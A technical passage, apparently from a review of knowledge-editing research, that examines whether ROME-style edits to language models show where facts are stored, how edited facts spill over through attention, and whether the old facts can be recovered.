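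The measured specificity suggests that edits still affect neighbouring subjects. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL in batches of 100, Fang and colleagues reported a specificity of 66.4% for AlphaEdit, compared with 60.5% for MEMIT and 78.5% for the unedited model. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the AlphaEdit result at 66.1%. Some of the loss may occur because the null space is approximate. Another likely cause is that the projection protects only keys in the span of the sample. Suresh and Hariharan stress that the guarantee applies to this fixed snapshot of the model's knowledge. A neighbour's key can have a component outside that span, just as the edited subject's key must have one for the edit to work.

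AlphaEdit also gives the clearest case of an override in the weights. If we add a third hidden unit to the worked example, inactive for all the stored keys, and set $k_* = (1, 0, 1)$, the projection confines the edit to the third column of the matrix. The first two columns, which produced the old output, don't change. If another prompt about the same subject leaves the third unit inactive, the layer returns exactly what it did before the edit.

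## Whether a fact must be edited where it is stored

Meng and colleagues intended ROME partly as a test of where a language model stores facts. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and rewriting one of those layers changed the model's answer. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations. But a successful edit shows that a layer held the fact only if the same edit would fail at a layer that doesn't hold it.

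The layer sweep in the ROME paper gives the inference some support. Edits generalized best in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing showed the strongest MLP effects, and poorly in later layers. However, the sweep compares averages across facts, and individual facts can differ greatly from them. If storage explains why edits succeed, a fact with a strong trace at some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak trace.

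### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on the 28-layer GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completes correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. ROME and MEMIT can change facts in GPT-J by editing layers 4 to 9 (counting the first layer as 1), but for many facts the largest effect was elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

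They then used ROME to edit each fact at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and at eight other layers from the first to the last. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o_*] - P_{\text{before}}[o_*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o_*]}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression across all layers, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

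The 94.7% is easy to overinterpret, because most of this variance must lie between layer 28, the last, and the other layers, each of which had an average ROME rewrite score above 96%. The architecture is enough to explain this difference. No attention layer follows the last MLP, so its output at "Tower" cannot reach the end of the prompt. Unless the subject ends the prompt, the gradient that ROME follows to find $v_*$ is therefore zero at layer 28, wherever the model stores the fact.

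Scores this close to the maximum also vary little within a layer, so the tracing effect has little variation to explain. ROME's scores on paraphrases vary more from fact to fact, which makes them a better test in this respect. Even there, the relation is weak. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and the tracing effect added 2.4 percentage points.

Another possible objection is that the model spreads each fact so widely that an edit at any layer changes part of it. Hase and colleagues checked this with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect as a predictor for these facts raised the explained variance in the rewrite score from 92.7% to 92.9%. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

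### Four variants of the editing task

Causal tracing measures what restores the correct answer when noise hides the subject, whereas a ROME edit installs a false answer for a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four variants of the editing task to bring the two closer together. They tested MEMIT and capped fine-tuning as well as ROME. The table shows what each edit is meant to do after the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and how much of the rewrite score's variance the layer and the tracing effect explain.

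| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard task) | Make "Sweden" probable | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
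| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

The tracing effect contributed most in fact forcing, the task that most resembles causal tracing, but even there it added only 3.2 points.

Fact erasure is the variant most relevant to overwriting. The tracing effect did not help predict the layers where erasure worked, although one would expect removal to work best at the layers that hold the association. However, the measure covers only the probability of "Spain" at the output, which an edit can lower by suppressing the word while leaving the association in the weights.

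Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at earlier or later layers. They state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had similarly proposed that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. They support the idea that middle layers are interchangeable by citing a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which they read as showing that reordering transformer layers changes little. But Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the damage that arbitrary swaps cause, so they would find their own hypothesis surprising if it were true.

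### Why the layer still matters

The layer sweep shows that some layers are better places to edit than others, but storage need not be the reason. The edited layer must be late enough for the vector at the last subject token to identify the whole name, since "Tower" by itself could belong to many buildings, and early enough for later attention heads to carry the new value to the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that heads extracted the subject's information mainly in the middle and upper layers. An edit placed after most of these heads can act only through the few that remain. Gradient descent may still find a vector that works for the edited prompt, but a paraphrase could rely on heads that come before the edit. This would explain why late edits generalize poorly even if the middle layers had never held the fact.

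The best layer to edit also depends on the measure. Hase and colleagues measured essence drift by how improbable the original model's descriptions of the subject were under the edited model. On this measure, editing later layers was generally better than editing earlier ones, roughly the reverse of the trend for the other scores.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues proposed a mechanism by which an edit could work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Their argument begins with a restricted form of activation patching. Let $k_A$ be the vector that enters $W$, the second matrix of some MLP layer, for "The Eiffel Tower is in", and $k_B$ the corresponding vector for "The Colosseum is in". Instead of replacing all of $k_A$, the experimenter replaces only its component along a direction $d$ of length 1:

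$$k_A' = k_A + \left(d^\top k_B - d^\top k_A\right) d$$

The layer's output then changes by

$$W k_A' - W k_A = d^\top (k_B - k_A)\; W d$$

The factor $d^\top(k_B - k_A)$ measures how the two prompts differ along $d$, and $Wd$ gives the direction of the change that the patch makes to the residual stream. The part of $d$ that picks up the difference and the part that produces the change may be unrelated in the unpatched model. So even if the patch changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the layer may not represent the city along $d$.

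A direction is causally disconnected if changing the activity along it cannot affect the model's output. In an MLP, this is true of every direction that $W$ maps to zero. These directions form the null space of $W$, and there are many of them. In GPT-2 Small, $W$ maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. A direction is dormant if it could change the output but has the same activity on both prompts. Patching along a disconnected direction does nothing because $W$ discards the change, and patching along a dormant one does nothing because there is no difference to copy. Now add the two and rescale the sum to length 1:

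$$d = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(d_{\text{disc}} + d_{\text{dorm}}\right), \qquad Wk_A' - Wk_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\; d_{\text{disc}}^\top (k_B - k_A)\; W d_{\text{dorm}}$$

The disconnected part detects which prompt is which, and the dormant part turns this difference into a change of output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplies it by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $x$. The unit $h_1$ is disconnected because its output weight is zero. $h_2$ is dormant because its activity is always zero, even though its weight is 2. All the information passes through $h_3$. The table shows what happens if the network receives the input 1 and the experimenter patches in activity from the input 5.

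| Patched direction | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the output is the same as if the patch had replaced the value in $h_3$. But $h_3$ still has the value 1 and still adds it to the output. The patch overrides that value by adding the other 4 through a unit that the network otherwise never uses.

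### From a patch to a ROME edit

A ROME edit also reads along one vector and writes along another. It shifts the layer's output for a key $k$ by $(u^\top k)\,r$, where $u$ determines which keys respond and the residual $r$ is what the edit adds. Makelov and colleagues asked whether some intervention on a single direction could have the same effect. They used a variant of the patch that allows $d$ to have any length and sets the source vector to zero:

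$$k' = k - (d^\top k)\,d, \qquad Wk' - Wk = -(d^\top k)\; W d$$

To match ROME, $Wd$ must point along $r$ and $-d^\top k$ must be proportional to $u^\top k$. The best solution has the form

$$d = \alpha W^{+} r + n, \qquad Wn = 0$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, so $W^{+}r$ is a hidden vector that $W$ maps to $r$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The vector $n$ lies in the null space, so it does not affect what the intervention writes, and one can choose it freely to make $d$ respond to the same keys as $u$.

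For CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME in layers 20 to 35. It had similar rewrite scores, read along nearly the same direction, and disturbed the layer's outputs to a similar degree overall. When Makelov and colleagues removed $n$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The remaining part of $d$ still writes along $r$, so the intervention had lost its response to the subject, almost all of which came from features of the key that the original matrix discards.

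This result has limits. ROME's default layer in GPT-2 XL is 18, just outside the range where the match was close. Makelov and colleagues compared only rewrite scores and the size of the disturbance, and did not check paraphrases or related facts. The dependence on $n$ is partly built in, because $W^{+}r$ only has to produce the right output, whether or not it responds to the edited subject.

They also ran the comparison in reverse, starting with patches. For pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they used gradient descent to find a direction along which a patch makes the model swap one answer for the other, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often succeeded, but patching the entire hidden vector of the same layer had a negligible effect, so the layer's ordinary activity did little to determine the answer. Each patch corresponds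 to a rank-one edit that makes the same change at the patched token, and using this edit instead of the patch gave nearly the same predictions.

We should therefore expect edits to work in many layers that do not store the fact, because an edit's two requirements do not depend on what the layer learned about the Eiffel Tower. First, $W$ must map some hidden vector to a useful output, which it does as long as it has full rank. Second, the hidden activations must distinguish the subject from others. The residual stream carries information about the subject through all the middle layers, and Makelov and colleagues argue that enough of it survives the MLP's nonlinearity, even within the null space of $W$.

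A control on a different task supports this. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something to an unnamed person, GPT-2 Small can fill in "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model's layer 8 MLP contributes little to this prediction, but Makelov and colleagues found a direction in that MLP that shifted the model towards the wrong name. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which cannot have stored anything from training.

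### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call such directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a dependence on the null space is a normal property of distributed representations. Hidden activity varies in many directions across inputs, and they see no reason why these would exclude the directions that the next matrix discards.

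Their main example is the three-unit network. They split the direction $h_3$, which plainly carries the signal, into a part inside the null space of the output weights and a part outside it. Patching along all of $h_3$ raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching along only the outside part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, raises it to 1.8. Without its null-space part, $h_3$ loses 80% of its effect, so this faithful direction also counts as an illusion.

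The arithmetic is correct, but the 80% loss depends on leaving the part outside the null space shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, with nothing lost. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but direct calculation shows the opposite. The test still fails, however, because the network has a single output and so only one direction lies outside the null space. The supposedly illusory direction $(h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ therefore reduces to the same vector as $h_3$ and also passes. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect and does better than $h_3$. The null-space test therefore cannot properly distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the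 directions' roles.

The test was more informative in a real model. On the task with Mary and John, removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction reduced its effect from 46.7% to 13.5% of the difference between the two names' scores. The effect of a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

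Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiment on factual recall because it fits one direction to a single pair of facts and evaluates it on that same pair. Many directions could pass such a test without explaining how the model recalls anything. This is a serious objection to treating the directions as explanations, but it also applies to ROME as evidence about storage, because ROME fits $v_*$ to a single fact by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues agree that directions of this kind will be common in MLP layers. The argument about editing depends only on their existence, whether or not one calls them illusions.

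### Edits at random locations

An edit should count as evidence for a location only if it works better there than at a location picked at random. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for edits to the outputs of attention heads in Alpaca-7B, which were meant to make the model's answers more truthful. They did not edit MLP layers or individual facts.

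An earlier method selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads by training simple classifiers to detect truthful answers from each head's output. It then added a fixed vector to each selected head. Wang and Veitch found that, with the method's vectors, editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing random sets often worked just as well. The selected heads' apparent advantage had come from the earlier method's weaker way of choosing vectors.

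Editing single heads led to the same conclusion. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 were each enough to match the fine-tuned model, and none of the 5 had stood out in the classifier test. Each edit is a rank-one change that writes through the chosen head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The chosen head determines what the edit can write, while the information that triggers it may come from other heads. As in Makelov and colleagues' account of ROME, a successful edit can combine reading and writing in a way that the unedited model did not.

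Truthfulness is a broad tendency that many attention heads might influence, so the numbers don't apply to single facts. But the problem with the inference also affects ROME, because ROME optimizes what it writes, and a strong optimizer can make many locations look important.

### What a successful edit shows about storage

A successful ROME edit shows that the activity entering $W$ distinguishes the subject from others, and that the rest of the network can turn a change in the layer's output into the new answer. It doesn't show that the layer produced the old answer. To test that, one has to remove the layer's contribution from the unedited model and check whether "Paris" becomes less probable. Meng and colleagues came closer to this test when they froze the MLP outputs at the subject during causal tracing, but they froze a series of layers, so the result doesn't isolate the layer that ROME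 edits.

The GPT-J results also bear on whether edits overwrite facts, because ROME raised the new object's probability almost as far as possible at every layer tested except the last. If one layer holds the association with Paris, a successful edit at any other layer leaves it in the weights. If several layers each hold part of the association, an edit to one of them leaves the other parts. Only an edit to a layer that holds the entire association could remove all of it, and the rewrite score would look the same in every case. Even if an edit causes later layers to stop adding Paris to the residual stream, the association is still in their weights.

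## How the edited fact travels through the unchanged layers

To check whether later layers stop adding support for Paris, researchers can run the original and edited models on the same prompt and compare what each layer contributes. Part of the result follows from the method, because ROME fits $v_*$ to the downstream layers. The comparison is more informative about which heads carry "Rome", what happens to the support for Paris, and whether the model also outputs "Rome" when the prompt asks for something other than a location.

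### Dividing the answer among the layers

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured how much each attention and MLP layer adds to the log-probability of an answer. Their tool, neuron-level knowledge attribution, applies the logit lens before and after each component. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the last position just before a component adds its output $c$. The component's contribution to a token $y$ is

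$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

where $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability that $y$ would have if the model decoded $h$ straight away. One component's $h + c$ is the next component's $h$, so the intermediate terms cancel when we add up the contributions. The total is the log-probability at the output minus the log-probability from the initial embedding alone. Editing an MLP doesn't change that embedding. The differences

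$$\Delta C(y) = C_{\text{edited}}(y) - C_{\text{original}}(y)$$

therefore add up to the whole change in the token's log-probability, and each one is the share of a single component.

Cao and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one MLP layer, and in-context editing. In-context editing changes no weights and puts the new fact in the prompt with 16 demonstrations. They evaluated the methods on 120 edits from CounterFact. For the attribution, they averaged the differences over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method, keeping only facts the original model got right.

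In successful edits, attention layers from the middle of the network onwards accounted for most of the new object's gain. MLP layers added almost nothing to it in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B. Both attention and MLP layers contributed less to the old object than before the edit, mainly in the middle of the network. The patterns were similar for all four methods.

The contrast with failed edits is hard to interpret for ROME because Cao and colleagues report that it succeeded on all 120 edits in both models. The failed cases must come from other records or depend on a different criterion.

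They describe the old object's loss as suppression, but a layer can have a negative $\Delta C$ for Paris without lowering Paris's score. It may have stopped raising that score as it did before the edit. Or it may raise only Rome's score, which reduces Paris's probability through the softmax. Suppose that only these two tokens matter, and that Paris has a score of 3 and Rome a score of 0 before some attention layer. Paris then has a probability of 95%. If the layer adds 6 to Rome's score, Paris falls to 5%, and the layer's contribution to Paris is −3, although Paris's own score hasn't changed. That would be an override in the plainest sense, but the attribution scores would record it as suppression.

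This explanation works less well for the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, which added little support for the new object. Their weights are unchanged, but they probably add less support for Paris than before because their input from attention has changed.

The scores also cover only the last position, so they leave out what the edited MLP writes at the subject. Information from the subject can reach the last position only through attention, so attention would contribute most of the new object's gain under almost any account of editing. In-context editing produced a similar pattern without storing anything, so the pattern is not evidence that the model holds the new fact the way it holds a learned one.

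### Steering the same components

Attribution records what each component contributed, but it doesn't test whether changing a component changes the answer. Cao and colleagues therefore added a steering experiment on unedited models. For each fact, they collected activity at the last position from source prompts and target prompts, reduced it to 512 dimensions, and fitted a linear map from one set to the other. They applied this map to chosen components while the model ran, whenever a detector classified the prompt as about the fact.

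In GPT-2 XL (layers 0 to 47), steering only the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new object on the edited prompt in 98% of cases. This fell to 18% for layers 0 to 25 and 23% for layers 31 to 47. Steering the MLP outputs worked in at most about 4% of cases in any window tested. These results agree with the attribution and also show that changing the middle layers' attention outputs is enough to change the answer.

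Cao and colleagues recommend a variant that steers the residual stream just after each attention layer adds its output. This variant reached 99% in layers 15 to 40 but 100% in layers 31 to 47, so the results give little reason to prefer the middle layers. This is unsurprising, because the residual stream at that point contains everything that earlier layers have added. Neither variant shows that a ROME edit depends on these attention outputs. Testing that would require restoring the original outputs in an edited model and checking whether the new object disappears.

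### One head before and after an edit

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced individual edits down to single attention heads. They looked for a circuit, a small set of connections among the attention heads, MLP layers, input and output that is enough to produce an answer. To find it, they set the connections to zero one by one and discarded each one whose removal barely lowered the answer's log-probability. In GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, circuits with less than a tenth of the connections kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to build them.

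One ROME edit made the model complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". In the original model, head 3 of layer 15 attended to "controller" and passed on "controller". After the edit, the same head passed on "Intel", which was the top-ranked token by layer 15. The edit evidently put its information where an existing head could read it.

Yao and colleagues then edited layers 6, 12 and 18 in turn. With ROME, the new object reached its best rank a few layers after the edited one, while with fine-tuning it rose sharply in rank at the edited layer itself. When they fine-tuned layer 0, that layer's output gave "Intel" a score above 10 and ranked it first.

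The difference probably comes from where each method writes. ROME fits its update to the subject's key, so the edit has little direct effect at the last position, and the new object appears there only after attention moves it from the subject. Fine-tuning can instead train the MLP to respond to the last position's own key and write the answer there, where the output is computed, bypassing recall from the subject.

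Some of ROME's gradual build-up may be an effect of the logit lens, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge can mislead in early layers. The example also can't show what happens to an old fact when an edit replaces it, because this edit supplied a fact the model was missing. Intel did create the Platform Controller Hub, but the original model gave "Intel" a probability near zero.

After either kind of edit, the model also named Intel as the creator of Windows Server. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that edits may add signals to a circuit without altering what the model has stored. They may be right, but the example is weak evidence because, algebraically, the update can shift a neighbouring subject's output whether or not the old association is still in the weights.

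In a second case, which concerns the relation, an edit changed the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. When asked for the currency or the capital of his home country, the edited model answered "China". The head that extracted the correct answer to such questions in the original model extracted "China" in the edited one.

### Spill-over into unrelated prompts

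If heads pick up the new object regardless of the question, mentioning the edited subject should disturb other answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, call this problem "loud facts". They used ROME to place the Louvre in Rome in GPT-2 Medium. When the preceding text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. The edit raised the model's highest token score, which suggests that it did more than replace Paris with Rome.

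CounterFact's specificity score doesn't capture this effect, because Meng and colleagues test neighbouring subjects in prompts that don't mention the edited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues built CounterFact+ by putting the edited statement in front of each of these prompts. After "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", for example, the model should still prefer French. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the correct object is more probable than the new one.

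| Model | Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 78 | 52 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| | Capped fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, probably because the prompt now contains the new object and models tend to repeat recent words. Edited models should therefore be compared with unedited ones within the last column. ROME lowers GPT-2 XL's score from 52% to 14% on CounterFact+, but by only two points on the original test.

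Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the edited and unedited models' whole next-token distributions to catch changes to words other than the two objects. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the KL divergence between the two distributions was about 22 times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact.

Ordinary neighbourhood prompts and CounterFact+ prompts test different ways an edit can do damage. In an ordinary neighbourhood prompt, the update acts mainly through the interference coefficient of the neighbour's key, which ROME keeps small on average. A CounterFact+ prompt contains the edited subject, whose key is close to $k_*$. The edited layer therefore returns roughly $v_*$ at that position, and attention can carry the result to every later position. An update that interferes less with other keys won't prevent this, because the edit is meant to return $v_*$ for the edited subject. Even AlphaEdit's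 projection, which protects the keys of other facts, doesn't prevent it.

### Attention weights and what attention passes on

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, separate the weights that an attention head gives to the tokens from the information that it passes on. The output of a head at the last position is

$$o = \sum_j A_j\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

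where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $A_j$ is the weight on that token, and $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head passes on. Suppose that an edit changes the subject's vector from $x$ to $x'$ and, as a result, the weight on it from $A$ to $A'$. The subject's part of the output then changes by

$$A'W_{OV}x' - A\,W_{OV}x = A\,W_{OV}(x' - x) + (A' - A)\,W_{OV}x'$$

The first term on the right is new content at the old weight, and the second is extra weight on the subject. The first term alone would describe an edit that only replaced one city with another in the subject's vector. An attention head's weights sum to 1, so extra weight on the subject leaves less for the rest of the prompt, including the words that express the relation. Attribution scores measure attention's total contribution and do not separate the two terms.

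Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, argue that the extra weight is a main cause of spill-over. They edited 1,683 facts, one at a time. In one test, they prompted the model for an unrelated property of the edited subject, using prompts such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is" after an edit that moves the tower to New York. They used GPT-4 to filter out properties the edit might reasonably change. On this relation test, ROME reduced GPT-J's score from 79.7% to 11.9%. The edited model gave the new object an average probability of 48.4%, against 3.3% for the correct answer. On a test built like CounterFact+, the score fell from 62.0% to 30.4%.

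On the CounterFact+-style prompts, the edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. To locate the cause, the researchers copied activity from the edited model into the original, six layers at a time. Copying MLP outputs from around the edited layer reproduced up to 4.59 points of the loss, and copying attention outputs from the middle and upper layers, at the last position, reproduced up to 3.74. The two figures add up to more than the total because they measure successive stages of the same path, in which the MLP writes a vector that the attention heads then carry forward.

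That experiment copied whole attention outputs, so the fault could still lie in either term. Wang and colleagues next measured how far the edit shifted the attention weights at the last position. Larger shifts went with a higher probability of the new object, with correlations of 0.49 on the CounterFact+-style test and 0.62 on the relation test. The distance the subject's vector had moved was a poorer predictor, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31. These correlations don't establish a cause, because an edit with a strong signal could produce both the shift and the wrong answer.

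To check whether over-attention to the subject causes the spill-over, researchers restored the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This removed the extra attention in those layers but still let the heads pass on the new content. The new object's probability fell by 54.0% on one test and by 89.6% on the other. Restoring only one score per head, which sets how much the last position attends to the edited subject's last token, had nearly the same effect. Over-attention therefore causes a large part of the spill-over, and the rest may come from heads passing on the new content at normal attention weights.

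Wang and colleagues also report that the correct answer's probability rose by 28.6% on one test and 739.2% on the other. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their averages. Even from the lower starting point of 3.3%, a 739.2% rise would bring the probability to about 28%, three times what the unedited model assigns, so the figure may come from a different set of prompts.

### Editing without help from the attention weights

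To test whether an edit needs the extra weight at all, Wang and colleagues ran ROME on 100 facts in GPT-2 XL but blocked the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights. The optimization could then improve $v_*$ only by changing what the heads pass on. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%, but many of the others left it with a very low probability.

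The first group suggests that, for many facts, supplying new content is enough and the heads can process it with their existing weights. These edits also spilled over less, scoring 40.3% on the CounterFact+-style prompts, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME and 56.0% for the unedited model. However, the score on paraphrases dropped from 100% to 91.0%.

For the harder facts, blocking the gradient reduced success on the edited prompt from 98.4% to 71.4%. Ordinary ROME had especially poor specificity on these facts, at 9.0%. The harder a fact was to edit with the gradient blocked, the more ROME shifted the attention weights (a correlation of 0.75). Wang and colleagues conclude that ROME takes a shortcut by shaping the subject's vector so that attention heads give it more weight, rather than by integrating the fact.

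Even with the gradient blocked, the finished edit can still shift the attention weights as a side effect, so the experiment shows only that many edits succeed without optimizing for that shift. It also doesn't explain why some facts are harder to edit. The original model's attention heads may give little weight to certain subjects or be unable to pass on certain objects.

### Penalizing the extra attention

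Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to ROME's loss for $v_*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{l}\sum_{h \in H_l} D_{KL}\!\left(A_{l,h}(S_j)\,\big\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}(S_j)\right)$$

Here $A_{l,h}(S_j)$ is the distribution of attention weights from the last position of prompt $S_j$, for head $h$ in layer $l$ of the original model, and $A^z_{l,h}(S_j)$ is the same with the trial vector $z$ in place. The set $H_l$ contains only the heads that now give the subject's last token more weight than any head in that layer did originally. Penalizing every head worsened both edit success and specificity, so some change in attention seems harmless or even useful.

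The table shows the results for ROME on five models, in percent.

| Model | Relation test: unedited | ROME | ROME + SADR | CounterFact+-style test: unedited | ROME | ROME + SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 85.7 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 79.7 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 92.7 | 29.4 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 94.9 | 34.9 | 56.3 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
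| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 83.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 |

Success on paraphrases fell by about three points at most, but on GPT-J the new object's average probability on paraphrases dropped from 76.9% to 53.7%. Some of ROME's generalization apparently depends on the same extra attention that causes the spill-over.

Even with the penalty, every model still scores far lower on the relation test than it did before editing. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. This is consistent with the algebra of the update, and constraining attention cannot restore what the edited layer used to contribute about the tower's colour.

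The problem also affects methods other than locate-and-edit. MEND and WISE, which keeps edits in a separate side memory, both scored about 25% on the relation test with GPT-J.

### How the signal differs from a learned fact

ROME edits do seem to use the existing recall path, since the head switched from "controller" to "Intel" and edits succeeded without optimized attention weights. According to Geva, Bastings and colleagues, the relation determines which of the subject's attributes the heads extract. But this selection often fails for an edited subject, and the model answers a question about colour with the name of a city.

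ROME's objective explains much of the difference. It targets a far higher probability for the edited fact than the model gives most facts it has learned, and increasing attention to the subject is an effective way to reach that probability.

A strong signal also does not guarantee a stable answer. Cao and colleagues tested prompts that dispute the edit. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL still gave the new object in 36% of cases when the prompt only rejected it, and in 7% when the prompt also restated the old fact. In the second case, the model may have just copied the old object from the prompt. We can't tell whether 36% is low without the same test on facts the model learned in training.

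Tests for spill-over need the same control. A learned fact that the model states with near certainty might also spill over into unrelated answers, so researchers would need to compare edited and learned facts that the model states with similar confidence before attributing the spill-over to the edit.

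## Whether the old fact can be recovered

ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so anything the other layers store about the Eiffel Tower and Paris stays in the model. Experiments can test whether what remains is enough to produce "Paris" again, and whether the edited matrix still helps produce that answer. Researchers have tried to recover old answers by altering the edited weights and by altering the prompt. Neither method counts as recovery if it uses the original weights or supplies the old answer.

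### What the edited matrix still contains

For the edited matrix itself, the algebra gives part of the answer. The update adds $r u^\top$ to $W$, so for any direction $q$ at right angles to $r$,

$$q^\top W' = q^\top W + (q^\top r)\,u^\top = q^\top W$$

The edit changes the layer's output only along $r$. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and the output in the 1,599 dimensions orthogonal to $r$ is the same as before for every key, including $k_*$. Someone who knew $u$ and the direction of $r$ would need only the length of $r$ to restore $W$ exactly.

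Even without $u$, one can remove the edit by deleting everything the layer writes along $r$. With $\hat r = r/\|r\|$,

$$(I - \hat r \hat r^\top)\,W' = (I - \hat r \hat r^\top)\,W$$

Deleting that direction also removes whatever the original matrix contributed along it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where $W$ is the identity and $r = (-1, 3)$, the layer returned (1, 0) for the subject before the edit and (0, 3) after it. Deleting the direction of $r$ from the edited output gives (0.9, 0.3). If the first coordinate supports Paris and the second supports Rome, Paris leads again, but by 0.6 instead of 1.

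Youssef and colleagues did something close to this without any information about the edit. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components in descending order of size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

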